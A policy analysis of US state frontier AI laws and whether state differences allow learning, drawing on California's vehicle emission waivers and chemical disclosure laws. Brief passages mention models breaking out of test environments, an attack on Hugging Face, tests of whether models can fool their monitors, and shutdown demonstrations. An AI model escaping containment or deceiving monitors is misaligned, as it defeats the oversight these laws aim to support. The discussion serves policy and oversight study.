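Companies' policies on reporting breaches of their safety frameworks vary. Anthropic has had a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy since at least December 2025. That month, xAI wrote in its framework that employees could anonymously report failures to follow it and would be protected from retaliation. The June version omits this passage, though SB 53 still requires the company to run an anonymous reporting channel.

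Whistleblowers are better at revealing a serious breach than at showing how well companies comply in general. Employees may file no report because they have nothing to report or because they are afraid to. A low number of reports in the Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due in 2027, therefore won't show that companies are complying, just as a low count of incidents wouldn't.

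### What companies should disclose about internal use

Published frameworks are least informative about how companies use their own models. SB 53 doesn't specify what large developers must put in their confidential summaries for the state. Two companies could therefore file documents with almost nothing in common, and even an official with access to both could not compare them.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a common set of questions. Their examples fall into four groups:

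- **Capabilities:** How do the models used internally relate to the public ones? How do they score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing do they use?
- **Usage:** What tasks do they perform, and do they run without human direction for seconds, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures:** How does the company monitor the models, and has it deliberately tried to make them fool the monitors?
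- **Governance:** Which uses does the company prohibit, who has access, and what will it do if a model behaves in a worrying way?

Several of these questions bear directly on the events of 2026. A company required to state how long its agents run unsupervised and how it had tested its monitoring would have had to look into both. Officials might also have noticed that one developer's answer was much weaker than the others'. This might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but officials would have had some warning of where to look.

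The proposal covers any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research, training or safety testing, including publicly available models. Other researchers define internal deployment as use of a model available only inside the company. The broader definition seems more useful, because access to a company's training systems lets a public model do damage that it couldn't do when used by a customer.

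Developers could object that their answers would reveal research strategy to competitors. A sudden shift of computing power toward internal use, for instance, might tip off rivals to a new model months before its release and push them to speed up. The proposed solution is to publish only summaries or delayed figures and give regulators the details in confidence. Some companies already volunteer such facts. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model.

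Running difficult tests regularly is also a burden, so companies could report results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues admit that the most capable models may soon score near the maximum on some of these tests, which would make the results less informative. They also admit that no form of disclosure fully protects a company whose practices would look bad to a regulator.

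California's law gives Cal OES no clear power to impose a common questionnaire, so the legislature would probably have to grant it that power. New York's office could impose one by regulation from January 2027. If it shared the answers with federal officials, they could for the first time compare how the leading companies use their own models.

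## Whether differences between states allow comparison

If officials could compare companies' answers, they would learn which developers take more care with their own models, but not whether a state law had made any of them more careful. To find that out, Congress would need something like an experiment, with a difference in rules, an outcome measured the same way under each rule, and a comparison group that the rule does not affect. Without that group, nobody can tell what would have happened anyway.

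Bans on smoking in restaurants allow a fairly good comparison. A ban in one city changes little in a city 200 miles away, so researchers can compare smoking rates and restaurant income in both. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) sets a stricter standard that includes a clear problem statement, a testable hypothesis and ideally a replication. He also wants a sunset clause, so that legislators have to reassess the law before it becomes permanent. He credits SB 53's regular review of its definitions as a rare step in that direction.

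### One set of models for the whole country

The California, New York and Illinois AI laws give researchers few differences to compare. The Illinois law "largely tracks" the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three define a critical safety incident identically, and their thresholds for computing power and revenue cover the same few companies. New York's original bill would have covered a somewhat different set of models because it also limited coverage to those costing more than $100 million to train, but MultiState reports that the final version conforms to California's law.

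Companies' own practices remove most of the remaining differences between states. Frazier points out that AI labs do not carry out separate training runs for separate states, whereas pig farmers can raise some animals to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, much as carmakers once built separate cars for California. Training a different model for each state is impractical. A developer also has one security team and one set of internal safety procedures, so it tends to follow the strictest state rule everywhere.

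The Illinois audit requirement is the clearest example of a difference between states that does not allow comparison. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks it as the most significant difference among the three laws. But each company has only one safety program, so the Illinois audit will cover the same program the company uses in every other state. The company must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's SB 53 does not require an audit, but California cannot serve as the comparison group because its large developers will be audited under the Illinois law.

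Deadlines work in much the same way. New York and Illinois require an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A company that has already reported an incident to the first two states gains very little by waiting to tell California.

A company that reports an incident to New York by day 3 could still take the full 15 days to write its California report. Officials could then compare the two reports to see how much the company learned in between, and California could use that information in deciding whether to shorten its own deadline. The reports are confidential, but New York's office may share its copies with other government bodies.

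Whistleblower rules might allow a comparison between states, because they protect employees, who work in a particular place. California and Illinois protect certain employees of frontier developers, while New York's law has no such section. A developer with safety staff in San Francisco and New York City might have people doing the same job under different protections. But very few people do this work, and fewer still file a report, so a comparison would have few cases to draw on.

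Measuring outcomes is about as hard as finding a comparison group. Incident reporting began with these laws, so there is no count from before 2026 to use as a baseline, and no count for companies the laws don't cover. The three states also don't provide three independent measurements, because a company will normally report the same event to each of them.

The duplication does let officials check one state's reports against another's. Because the definitions match, the three states should receive nearly the same reports each year. If New York counted six incidents and California two, either some company had failed to file in California or it had interpreted the same words differently for different agencies.

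### How little eight companies can show

Even if a future law exempted some large developers and someone counted containment failures at every company, regulated or not, the number of companies would limit what anyone could conclude. An exact permutation test quantifies that limit.

Take eight invented companies, four of them under the rule. Suppose the result is as clean as it could be, and each regulated company has fewer failures than any unregulated one. If the rule had no effect, "regulated" would be an arbitrary label, and any four of the eight companies could have carried it. The number of ways to choose them is

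8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

Only one of those 70 choices puts the four best companies in the regulated group, and one other puts the four worst there, which produces an equally large gap in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the rule did nothing, which here is 2/70, or about 0.03. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05, so a perfect result with eight companies just passes.

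| Companies | Split | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With six companies, no result could be statistically significant, however large the rule's effect. With eight, a single exception would make the result non-significant. If the worst regulated company did slightly worse than the best unregulated one, a rank-based test would give a p-value of 4/70, or about 0.06.

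The evidence is even weaker when the states are the units of analysis. If Illinois were the only one of the three states to require audits, it would have a one-in-three chance of having the best record even if audits had no effect.

These figures are also optimistic, because the test assumes that every split was equally likely, but lawmakers choose companies by size, so the two groups would differ from the start. And if researchers checked ten unrelated outcomes for the same eight companies, they would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one "perfect" result by luck.

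A state could learn more from the same companies by comparing model releases. It might randomly choose ten of the next twenty releases for an intensive outside test, which allows 184,756 possible splits. Releases from the same company resemble one another, so the state would learn less than it would from twenty independent releases, but the comparison would still be real. The state would also be deliberately testing some models less than others, which a safety agency might find hard to defend after an accident.

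### What a single national standard can still teach

Researchers could instead compare the same companies before and after a law takes effect, but models change faster than laws do. If models broke out of test environments more often in 2026, this may be because they had become better at hacking, and they might have broken out even more often without SB 53. Companies also began preparing for SB 53 before it took effect.

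The New York law and most of the Illinois law start on the same day, so nobody will be able to separate their effects. The effects of Illinois's audits, which start a year later in January 2028, may be easier to separate unless California passes a similar requirement in 2027. An ordinary California bill passed that year would also take effect in January 2028, and the California proposals include independent testing.

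Companies that become large enough for the law to cover them offer another before-and-after comparison. In Illinois, a developer that first qualifies as large after the audits begin has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it, and researchers could follow its conduct through the change. There may be only one or two such companies in a year, and a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is probably changing in many other ways.

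Europe's rules are different enough to be informative, at least about definitions. The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose whether to sign, sets several deadlines for incident reports. CSIS lists them:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

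European officials should therefore hear about many events that the American definition leaves out, as they did when OpenAI notified them of the Hugging Face attack. Comparing the incidents one company reports to the EU with those it reports to California would give a rough estimate of how many the narrower definition excludes. That estimate would be close to what Congress would need to interpret a year without reports. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act permits sharing such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

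Comparing Europe with the United States cannot show whose rules make models safer, because the leading companies are subject to both sets of rules and mostly develop the same models for both markets.

Some questions, such as what the requirements cost, can be answered without a comparison group. The fees that New York and Illinois will charge large developers should show roughly what the states spend on their part. The developers' own spending will be harder to establish. They would have spent much of the money anyway, since several companies published safety frameworks before any law required them, and a company that opposes regulation has a reason to report a high figure. Audit fees should be easier to establish because auditors' invoices will record them.

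A single state may also be enough to show whether a requirement is workable at all. Illinois's audit requirement calls for auditors who follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Such auditors are scarce. If every large developer finds a qualified auditor in 2028, Congress will know that a national audit requirement is feasible. If several cannot, that will be just as useful to know before the whole country depends on such audits.

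### Whether governments copy what works

Evidence from the states matters only if other lawmakers pay attention to it. Political scientists and economists have studied how policies spread among American governments, and their findings are mixed.

The best evidence of learning comes from health insurance. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) examined changes that states made to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. The program gives states federal money to insure children and lets them design much of the coverage. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) explains that Volden's method analyzes pairs of states, while earlier studies had analyzed single states. With pairs, a researcher can ask which state another state copied, as well as whether it changed its policy.

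Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs and for those made by legislatures instead of administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not simply their neighbors.

That is encouraging for the laboratory idea, but the comparison had two unusual advantages that frontier AI laws do not offer. Many states ran different versions of one program at the same time, and each version covered that state's own children.

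Governments also copy each other for reasons that have nothing to do with results. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these reasons by following antismoking laws in the 675 largest U.S. cities from 1975 to 2000. They looked at restrictions in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes, and they estimated each city's odds of adopting such a law in a given year. They found evidence for four mechanisms:

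- **Learning:** When the share of a state's population living under similar local laws rose by 10 percentage points, a city's odds of adopting one rose by 49%.
- **Competition:** A city with three equally large neighbors that lacked the restriction had 14% lower odds than a city with no near neighbors, presumably because it feared losing customers to them.
- **Imitation:** A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if the nearest bigger city already had one.
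- **Coercion:** A state law on the same subject lowered the odds of a local one by 26%, and a state law that preempted local rules lowered them by 94%.

Shipan and Volden estimated those figures one mechanism at a time. When they included all four mechanisms together, the effect of learning shrank by about a fifth, to roughly 38% higher odds. The effect of imitation shrank much more, to about 58% higher odds, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning from cities across the state. Two years after the bigger city acted, the estimated effect of imitation had dropped by nearly half, while the effect of learning had dropped by less than a quarter.

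Shipan and Volden had no measure of how well each city's law worked, so they measured learning by the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under such laws. They argue that this is reasonable for smoking restrictions because public health research found that the restrictions worked and because cities rarely repealed them. Nobody has comparable research on AI safety frameworks yet. If more states copy SB 53, the same measure would indicate learning even if no legislator had seen any results.

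Large cities were better at learning than small ones, as Shipan and Volden had predicted, because large cities tend to have more professional governments. Something similar seems to hold when policies move to a higher level of government. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local antismoking laws build momentum for a state law or make one seem unnecessary. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, local laws led to state laws where the state had a professional legislature and strong health advocates. Congress could respond to state AI laws in either way.

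#### The growing role of party

Both bodies of evidence for learning are from before about 2000, and the way policies spread has changed since. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies adopted from the 1950s through the 2010s. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether the earlier adopters were concentrated among the states most like it in location, in population and economy, in presidential voting, or in party control of state government. They then estimated how well each kind of similarity predicted adoption.

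Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36). The coefficient for similar voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48 over the same period. In states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by other states under the same party was not a consistent predictor before 2000, but it became the strongest predictor in the 2010s, at 0.64.

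One possible explanation is that Democratic and Republican voters now disagree more about policy. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by pooling data from the 2000s and 2010s and adding migration between states and survey measures of voters' policy views to their model. The coefficient for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55, which suggests that parties explain more than voters do. They also found that, since 1990, moving from divided to single-party government has raised a state's chance of adopting a policy that leans the new government's way by about two percentage points, relative to policies that lean the other way.

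DellaVigna and Kim sorted policies that economists had already evaluated into effective and ineffective ones, and found that partisanship now shapes the spread of both. This is the most worrying finding for the idea of states as laboratories. They could not measure the effectiveness of most policies in their data, so the finding doesn't show that lawmakers ignore results. But a good evaluation may influence mainly lawmakers in one party.

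They also simulated how an imaginary California law would spread. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. Under the patterns of the 2010s, it spread mostly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their AI laws, which fits the later pattern.

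Three adoptions are very few to judge from. Mallinson and Jansa examined 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and found that key results of policy adoption studies depend on how far a policy has spread when researchers study it.

#### Experiments that don't help the neighbors

Even if states learn from each other's results, they may choose experiments that are of no use to other states. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this with two states that prefer somewhat different policies. Each state picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. Both then see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's.

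In their example, an experiment costs 0.25, succeeds one time in three, and is worth 1 if it succeeds. A state on its own would go ahead, since the expected benefit is about 0.33. But if a neighbor is already trying an identical policy, the state's own experiment helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The expected benefit is then 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the state waits and copies its neighbor.

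Now suppose the neighbor chooses a policy that suits the first state badly, so that copying it would give the first state 0.25 less than a success of its own. If both experiments succeed, which happens one time in nine, the first state can use its own policy and avoid that loss. This raises the benefit of experimenting by about 0.03, to 0.25, which is just enough to make the experiment worthwhile. Each state therefore has a reason to pick a policy its neighbor would rather not copy. The country gets two experiments, but each is less useful to the other state than it could have been. The problem is worst between similar states, which would otherwise be the most tempted to free-ride.

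Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that lets the states experiment and later makes them all adopt one policy. States then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can make their experiments more similar. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander defends this kind of federal guidance as integral to making the laboratories work. Even in the model, though, forcing one policy on all states serves them poorly if they differ a lot, and central control is never better than decentralization if experiments succeed at least half the time. Central control also loses its advantage as the number of states grows. If experiments have a one-in-three chance of success, decentralization is already better with three states.

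The model predicts that independent states will pass different laws, but state laws on frontier AI are nearly copies of one another. The prospect of a federal law may have led states to converge, as in Callander and Harstad's tournament, though shared advocates and industry pressure are simpler explanations. In the model, each state's experiment succeeds or fails independently. Three states regulating the same companies will mostly observe the same result, so the similarity of their laws brings less benefit than it would in the model.

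A Michigan bill would add a more distinct experiment. It would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, if the developer had spent at least $100 million on computing over the previous year. It could therefore cover cheaper models that the other three laws exempt. CSIS reports that the bill is not close to passing, and that legislators might drop its coverage of cheaper models, as New York's did.

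## California's vehicle emission standards

California's limits on car exhaust are the standard example of a state experiment that shaped national rules. The state has set its own limits since the 1960s, and federal regulators later adopted much of what it had tried. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), an independent National Research Council review requested by Congress, concluded that California's program had been "beneficial overall". The program mostly deserves its reputation, but some of California's influence came from bargaining power rather than evidence. The two are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same federal rule.

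### How California won the right to differ

In the 1950s, researchers linked worsening air quality in Southern California to the growing use of cars. In 1966 the state issued limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new passenger vehicles. The consultancy MJB&A (2018) identifies these limits as the first tailpipe standards anywhere.

Carmakers opposed state emission limits. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, once California had limits, the industry argued that the state was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. It began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others considered their own rules. In 1965 Congress let the federal government set limits for new vehicles. James Quigley, an assistant secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, had told senators that if you were a carmaker facing different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania,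 you "would go out of your mind". In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

California's members of Congress won an exception. The 1967 law requires the federal government to waive the ban on state standards, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted emission standards (other than rules on crankcase fumes) before March 30, 1966, and only California had. Representative John Moss told the House that the state offered "a unique laboratory" for pollution controls that the whole country could use.

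Congress rewrote the conditions in 1977, and the process now has four steps:

1. California adopts a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. Before 1977 every single standard had to pass this test, so the state could not accept a looser limit on one pollutant to get a tighter limit on another.
2. California asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, and the EPA invites public comment.
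3. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that manufacturers cannot develop the necessary technology in time at a reasonable cost.
4. Under Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, other states may then adopt the California standard without asking the EPA. Their version must be identical, and they must adopt it at least two years before the model year begins.

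In 1990 Congress also barred these other states from doing anything that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and federal versions. Carmakers therefore never face more than two sets of standards.

The EPA has granted most of California's waiver requests, though often slowly. The state requested a waiver for its onboard diagnostic system rules in August 1990 and received it in October 1996, after the rules had taken effect. In another case that the National Research Council describes, the EPA approved standards for 1996 to 1998 models in August 1999.

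Congress had few results to learn from when it imposed the 1967 ban, only a year after California issued its tailpipe limits. Legislators justified the ban mainly by the cost and confusion of conflicting state rules. California had shown that a state could pass tailpipe limits and that others would want to follow. Congress hoped to learn the technical lessons later.

### The Low-Emission Vehicle program

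The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, approved the Low-Emission Vehicle program in 1990. CARB defined four categories of car, from "transitional low-emission" to "zero-emission", and let each manufacturer sell any mix of them as long as its fleet met an average limit on smog-forming organic gases. For passenger cars, that limit fell by about three-quarters, from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003.

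The average weights each model by its sales. For example, a hypothetical company that sold 30,000 cars emitting 0.10 grams per mile and 60,000 emitting 0.04 would average 0.06 and just meet the 2003 limit. Companies could therefore take longer to clean up the most difficult models. A company whose average was below the limit earned credits, which it could save or sell.

Manufacturers said the standards were not feasible in the time available. CARB disagreed, and expected them to comply by installing electrically heated catalysts, because a car emits most of its remaining pollution just after a cold start. Instead, manufacturers developed catalysts that tolerated more heat and could therefore be placed close to the engine, where they warmed up quickly. This was cheaper, and it helped bring gasoline cars close to zero emissions, which neither the industry nor the government had expected.

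Two national programs followed, and they provide different evidence about how well the laboratory worked.

The National Low Emission Vehicle program began as a bargain between northeastern states and car manufacturers. In October 1991, the thirteen members of a commission of northeastern states pledged to adopt California's standards, as Section 177 allowed. In the fall of 1993, before the California program had completed its first model year, manufacturers offered to sell cleaner cars in the other 49 states if the northeastern states gave up the California program. They particularly wanted to avoid its requirement to sell electric cars. The EPA completed the voluntary program in early 1998, after more than four years of negotiations. New cars became cleaner in the Northeast from 1999 and in the rest of the country from 2001, although federal law did not allow the EPA to impose new standards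 before the 2004 model year.

California had hardly any results to show when the carmakers offered a deal that ended up benefiting the whole country. The carmakers wanted to avoid facing California's rules in a growing number of states. The National Research Council acknowledges that they would have had no reason to make a deal if other states had not had the legal right to copy California.

The second program, the EPA's Tier 2 standards for 2004 and later models, is much better evidence of learning. When the EPA wrote them in the late 1990s, manufacturers had been selling cars under the California program for several years, and the EPA set limits that matched what the new technology could do. It borrowed California's fleet average and choice of categories. It also ordered refiners to remove most of the sulfur from gasoline, because sulfur damages the new catalysts. California already had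 low-sulfur gasoline. The committee judged California's program "primarily responsible" for making the federal standards stricter than they would otherwise have been. This is expert judgment, since nobody can observe what the EPA would have done without California's program, but the mechanism is easy to follow, because manufacturers already selling such cars in California could not credibly tell the EPA that they were impossible to build.

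Knowledge moved in the other direction too. The EPA usually led California on diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines.

California's results were much less informative about cost. Manufacturers keep their cost data confidential, and regulators often base their forecasts on technology that companies don't end up using, as with the heated catalysts. CARB also counted only the costs inside California, even when other states were likely to copy the rule. Four decades after California began setting separate standards, the committee still found a need for a comprehensive study of their cost.

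### The mandate that failed

The 1990 program also required large manufacturers to sell cars with no emissions, which had to make up 2% of each company's California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. CARB did not specify a technology, but at the time only battery-powered cars could qualify.

In 1990, CARB expected that by 2000 an electric car would cost about $1,350 more than a gasoline car because of its batteries. In 1994 it put the difference at $5,000 to $10,000, and in 2000 its staff estimated about $20,000.

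CARB had committed to reviewing the program every two years because it was so ambitious. For the 1996 review, it appointed an independent panel of battery experts, which reported that even if everything went right, cars with advanced batteries could not become available before 2000 or 2001. CARB then repealed the requirement for 1998 through 2002 and kept the one for 2003. In exchange, seven manufacturers agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads as a demonstration. They also agreed to sell low-emission cars nationwide years before federal law could require it, so the failed mandate helped produce the national program.

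CARB was slower to follow the evidence in 2000, when a second panel reported that the most promising battery would cost $9,500 to $13,000 and take a car only 70 to 100 miles. The board voted unanimously to keep the mandate anyway, then relaxed it four months later. Its staff also worried that constant reviews were making it hard for manufacturers to plan. By then, General Motors alone had spent an estimated $1 billion on the experiment.

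The National Research Council concluded that the mandate appeared to have failed, but that the episode supported using one state as a laboratory because the damage stayed within a small part of the national market. It also concluded that manufacturers had a good record of meeting limits that let them choose the method, whereas the early mandate in effect required one particular technology. Carmakers had asked to be rid of the mandate in 1993, two years before the first battery panel reported, so the lack of an electric car requirement in either national program is weak evidence that Washington learned from California's mistake.

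CARB's conclusion also became outdated. In 2003 it saw no viable path to battery cars for the general market and hoped fuel cells would succeed instead, but battery cars have since become a mass-market product. The trial was a good test of 1990s batteries, but if a state tests an AI safeguard in 2027, the results may go out of date much sooner.

### Greenhouse gases

In 2002 California's legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from cars. CARB's standards covered four gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, and required each manufacturer's average fleet emissions to decline from the 2009 model year through 2016. The EPA refused California a waiver under President George W. Bush and granted one in 2009 under President Obama. National greenhouse gas standards followed in 2010.

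The law professor Ann Carlson (2013) writes in *The President, Climate Change, and California* that a focus on California led Obama to his most significant action on climate change up to that time. She acknowledges that she risks being parochial, but the order of events supports her.

California had very little experience with these standards when the federal government acted, because it could not enforce them without a waiver. Its influence came from the detailed design its agency, which knew the industry, had given Washington, and from the prospect that several other states would adopt it, rather than from results. The two waiver decisions, made within about two years of each other, had opposite outcomes, and the main change between them was the president. The 2006 committee's favorable verdict does not cover these standards, because the committee made no findings on them.

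Opponents say the waiver no longer serves its purpose. *California's Radical Effort to Transform America's Auto Industry* (Bradbury, 2023) argues that CARB is using the coercive power of one big state to remake a national industry, and that its real target is global climate change, not local air. The point about local air is reasonable, since Congress granted the exception partly because of California's unusual smog, and greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever a car emits them. The point about size matters more as a criticism of states as laboratories, because each state that copies an untested California rule extends the experiment to more of the country, so a failure does more damage. Manufacturers had made the same complaint to the committee.

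### The waivers since 2025

On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed three congressional resolutions revoking waivers the EPA had granted in the last days of the Biden administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025) lists the rules that lost their waivers: one phasing out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, one requiring a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and one limiting nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

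Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority. The legal dispute centers on whether a waiver is a rule. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that the EPA had consistently held that its waiver decisions were not rules under federal administrative law. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had also advised that the act did not apply, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CRA by the Numbers 2025* (2025). California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. Eight days later, in a separate case, the Supreme Court held that several energy companies had standing to challenge an earlier waiver, as Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports.

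In June 2026 the EPA reclassified four more waivers, covering cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment, as rules and sent them to Congress. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction against the move, finding that California was likely to win. She described the EPA's arguments as "mind-numbing word calisthenics" (Mindock 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*).

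Senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on November 4 to overturn the injunction, arguing that Howell had intruded on Congress's control of its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. The lawsuit over the 2025 resolutions was still pending.

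If the resolutions survive, Congress will have ended California's trial of a gasoline phase-out about ten years before anyone could see the final result. Supporters of the resolutions can fairly reply that Congress created California's exception and may narrow it. Either way, a state experiment that depends on federal permission can lose that permission for reasons unrelated to its results.

### What the AI laws have in common with the car program

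The car program benefited from a common measure, an expert agency, separate vehicle fleets and a legal right to set different rules. The frontier AI laws fully share only the legal right, which is insecure.

California and the EPA both measured pollution in grams per mile, so an EPA engineer could tell what a California result meant for a federal limit. Frontier AI has no such unit. The threshold of 10^26 operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is a poor indicator of how safely a company runs it. Incident counts might eventually serve as a common measure, but the current definition excludes most known incidents. The nearest thing to an emission limit in any company's safety framework was probably xAI's cap on dishonest answers, which xAI dropped.

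CARB could judge the results because it had engineers. Like the EPA, it tests new technology with its own staff and outside contractors, and its board can change a standard by public vote. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable role, and New York's new office can write rules but still has to build expertise. The federal government probably has the stronger technical team on AI at present, in CAISI, whereas on cars CARB often knew things first and the federal government learned from it.

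Manufacturers could also build one car for California and another for the rest of the country. The cars sold elsewhere served as a comparison group, and a failed standard would affect only California's cars. Frontier models are the same in every state, so a state AI rule has neither benefit.

States currently have more freedom to set their own rules for frontier AI than for vehicle emissions. Any state can regulate frontier developers without a federal waiver, and its law need not match California's word for word. But states have this freedom only because Congress has not yet taken it away. California's authority to regulate vehicle emissions has not been safe even though it is written into federal law.

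California's car standards also differed from SB 53 in requiring companies to do something they said they could not do, and the outcome showed whether they were right. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they already do, so it cannot settle disputes about feasibility. Part of the state's November 2026 proposal could settle one such dispute, by requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. If they managed it, no developer could later credibly tell Congress that this was impossible.

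California could copy CARB's reviews more easily. SB 53's annual review covers only the law's definitions, but CARB's 1996 battery panel assessed whether a requirement was working and was independent enough to conclude that it wasn't.

### Copying the waiver for AI

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, offers the Clean Air Act as a model for federal AI law, describing a system in which federal standards set a baseline and states may adopt stronger protections. That description fits the act's rules for factories and power plants better than its rules for cars, under which the other 49 states can choose only between the federal standard and California's.

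If an AI law copied Section 177 strictly, other states could only adopt rules identical to California's. New York could not have shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois could not have added audits. Congress required identical standards for vehicles because designing and building a third kind of engine is expensive. Incident reports are much less expensive to vary, so an AI waiver could safely give states more freedom over disclosure rules. It should probably give them less freedom over how companies build models, because one state's rule would in effect apply everywhere.

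The legal tests would also need rewriting. To decide whether a state's AI rules are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", an official would need some way to measure the total protection each set provides. The test of "compelling and extraordinary conditions" suited a state with exceptional smog, but a catastrophe involving AI is no more likely to hurt Californians than anyone else. A waiver that takes six years would be useless. The 2006 committee suggested approving uncontroversial waivers quickly unless someone objects, and considering a limit of two years or less for the others. Even two years is too long for frontier AI, because several generations of models can be released and replaced in that time.

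Charlie Bullock of LawAI would rather have Congress proceed in small steps. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) argues that nobody can sensibly divide authority over a new technology in advance, and that Americans took decades to work out the division for electricity and aviation. Bullock wants Congress to displace only the kinds of state law that it replaces with federal rules. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers might displace state laws on those two subjects and leave rules on self-driving cars alone. The Clean Air Act developed in a similar way. Congress banned state standards in 1967, let other states copy California's in 1977 and added the "third vehicle" rule in 1990.

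This approach protects state experiments only on subjects that Congress has not addressed, and transparency is likely to be among the first it addresses. The draft Great American AI Act would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted by ArcaMax. States would not learn from enforcing a federal definition of a reportable incident whether a wider definition works better.

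A waiver limited to reporting could fill that gap. One state could require reports of escapes and break-ins that injure nobody, while the federal definition applied everywhere else. Developers would have to send some extra reports, and after a year or two federal officials could compare the two sets and see which incidents the federal definition excluded.

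## State and federal chemical disclosure laws

In 1986 Congress required factories to disclose how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and it left states free to require more. Massachusetts did so in 1989, and an economist later used the additional data to estimate how misleading the federal figures could be.

The chemical laws resemble the frontier AI laws more than California's car standards do, because they mostly make companies disclose what they do without limiting it. They are also old enough that researchers have checked whether disclosure changed anything and whether the reports were accurate.

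### Right-to-know laws before 1986

In the early 1980s Philadelphia passed an ordinance that gave people a right to information about toxic substances. About 18 states and 30 local communities followed with similar laws, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*. The center calls New Jersey's law the most comprehensive, though it helped design that law and may overrate it. New Jersey was then the country's second-largest chemical manufacturing state.

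New Jersey's right-to-know bill was introduced in the state Senate in September 1982 and approved on August 29, 1983, according to the New Jersey State Library's *Legislative History Checklist*. Employers had to report the toxic substances they used, stored or released. The state made these reports public and sent them to emergency services and county health departments. *Overview of the Implementation of a Statewide Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act* (1986) describes how officials were using two surveys to build a database of toxic substances across the state.

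In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate. The leak killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000, according to EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of workshop papers. Soon afterward a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in the hospital. On October 17, 1986, President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a national public record of toxic releases.

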